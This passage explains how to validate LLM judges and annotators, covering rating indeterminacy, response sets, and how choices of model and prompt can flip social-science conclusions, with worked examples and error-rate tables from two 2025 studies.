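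In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the method but saw it as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Only one person reviewed each pair and gave the final verdict after reading a description of the intended flaw. Some reviewers may have accepted flaws they wouldn't have raised themselves, so the true share of valid pairs could be lower.

### When several labels are defensible

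Most validations assume that each item has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when more than one label is reasonable. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and acceptable on another, and a single annotator may consider both labels reasonable. If the annotator has to pick one, the recorded label doesn't show that the other also seemed reasonable.

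In an invented example, 60 of 100 comments are clearly acceptable, 20 are clearly toxic and 20 could be either. When people have to choose, they label the last 20 acceptable. Judge A labels every clear case correctly but labels the 20 unclear comments toxic. Judge B labels the unclear comments acceptable, as people do, but also labels 10 of the clearly toxic ones acceptable.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
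|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's single labels | 80% | 90% |
| Indefensible labels | 0 | 10 |

Judge B scores higher on agreement with single labels, even though it makes all the real mistakes. Tests that compare a model with individual annotators, such as the alternative annotator test, have the same weakness if they use single labels.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and LLM judges for every label that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. Whoever uses the judge then decides how to treat unclear cases. A moderator might remove any comment that could be toxic, while a researcher might count only the clear cases.

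They compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual accuracy. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first when judged by single labels, but Mistral Small, which ranked seventh by single labels, ranked first when judged by response sets. Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were, the largest loss from choosing a judge by single labels.

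Collecting more single labels doesn't solve the problem. If half of the annotators call a comment toxic, they may all be certain but disagree, or they may all think either label is reasonable and choose at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single labels can't distinguish these cases unless the instructions say what to do when both labels are reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option for such items. In their simulations, one rating per item with instructions that covered this situation was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings with instructions that didn't.

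A written narrative fixes one meaning for an ambiguous search query, much as a strict rule does for a labeling criterion. This is reasonable for search because the person searching wanted something in particular. For toxicity or the quality of a research design, however, a strict rule may hide a disagreement that the evaluation should report.

### How annotation choices change a study's conclusion

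Researchers also use LLM labels as data, for example to test whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. The choice of model and prompt can change the answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its 18 models labelled texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

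The researchers used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For every hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with each set of LLM labels. They counted an LLM-based result as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

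| Labels | Found a false difference | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

In the first column, the percentage is out of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. In the next two, it is out of the remaining hypotheses. The overall error weights the two groups equally. Increasing model size helped less and less, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's overall error from 37% to 32%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 40% on average.

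False differences arise in the same way as wrong rankings of search systems. Suppose 30% of each party's sentences are right-wing, and a model recognises 80% of them. It also mislabels 10% of Labour's other sentences and 20% of the Conservatives' as right-wing, perhaps because it associates certain words with the right. The model will label 31% of Labour's sentences and 38% of the Conservatives' as right-wing. With 1,200 sentences per party, this difference is highly statistically significant, and adding more sentences would make it more significant.

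Some of the measured errors would occur with any imperfect labels. Conclusions changed most often when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold, where a few different labels are enough to cross it. A second set of human labels would also change some conclusions, and that rate would be a useful baseline. The study couldn't measure it because it removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and many of its tasks had only one label per text. But errors were also common when the result from human labels was far from the threshold, so closeness to it can't account for all of them.

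False findings become more likely when someone deliberately chooses the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. The figure was still 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models, a restriction a reviewer would probably accept. Prompt style explained almost none of the variation in errors on average, but that offers little protection because someone looking for a particular result needs only one prompt that produces it.

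When there was no real difference, tests using 100 human labels and no LLM labels still found a significant one about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added LLM labels without a correction. Statistical corrections reduced this rate to the intended level, but they could raise the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. This is consistent with the limited savings that corrections achieve for relevance labels.

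Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting the results of every combination tried. Builders of retrieval benchmarks can also choose a model and prompt after seeing the results. For example, someone who has tested ten prompts for an LLM judge can publish only the ranking that puts a favoured system first, and nobody else would know. Fixing the prompt before seeing any rankings prevents this, and publishing all ten rankings shows whether the winner depends on the prompt.
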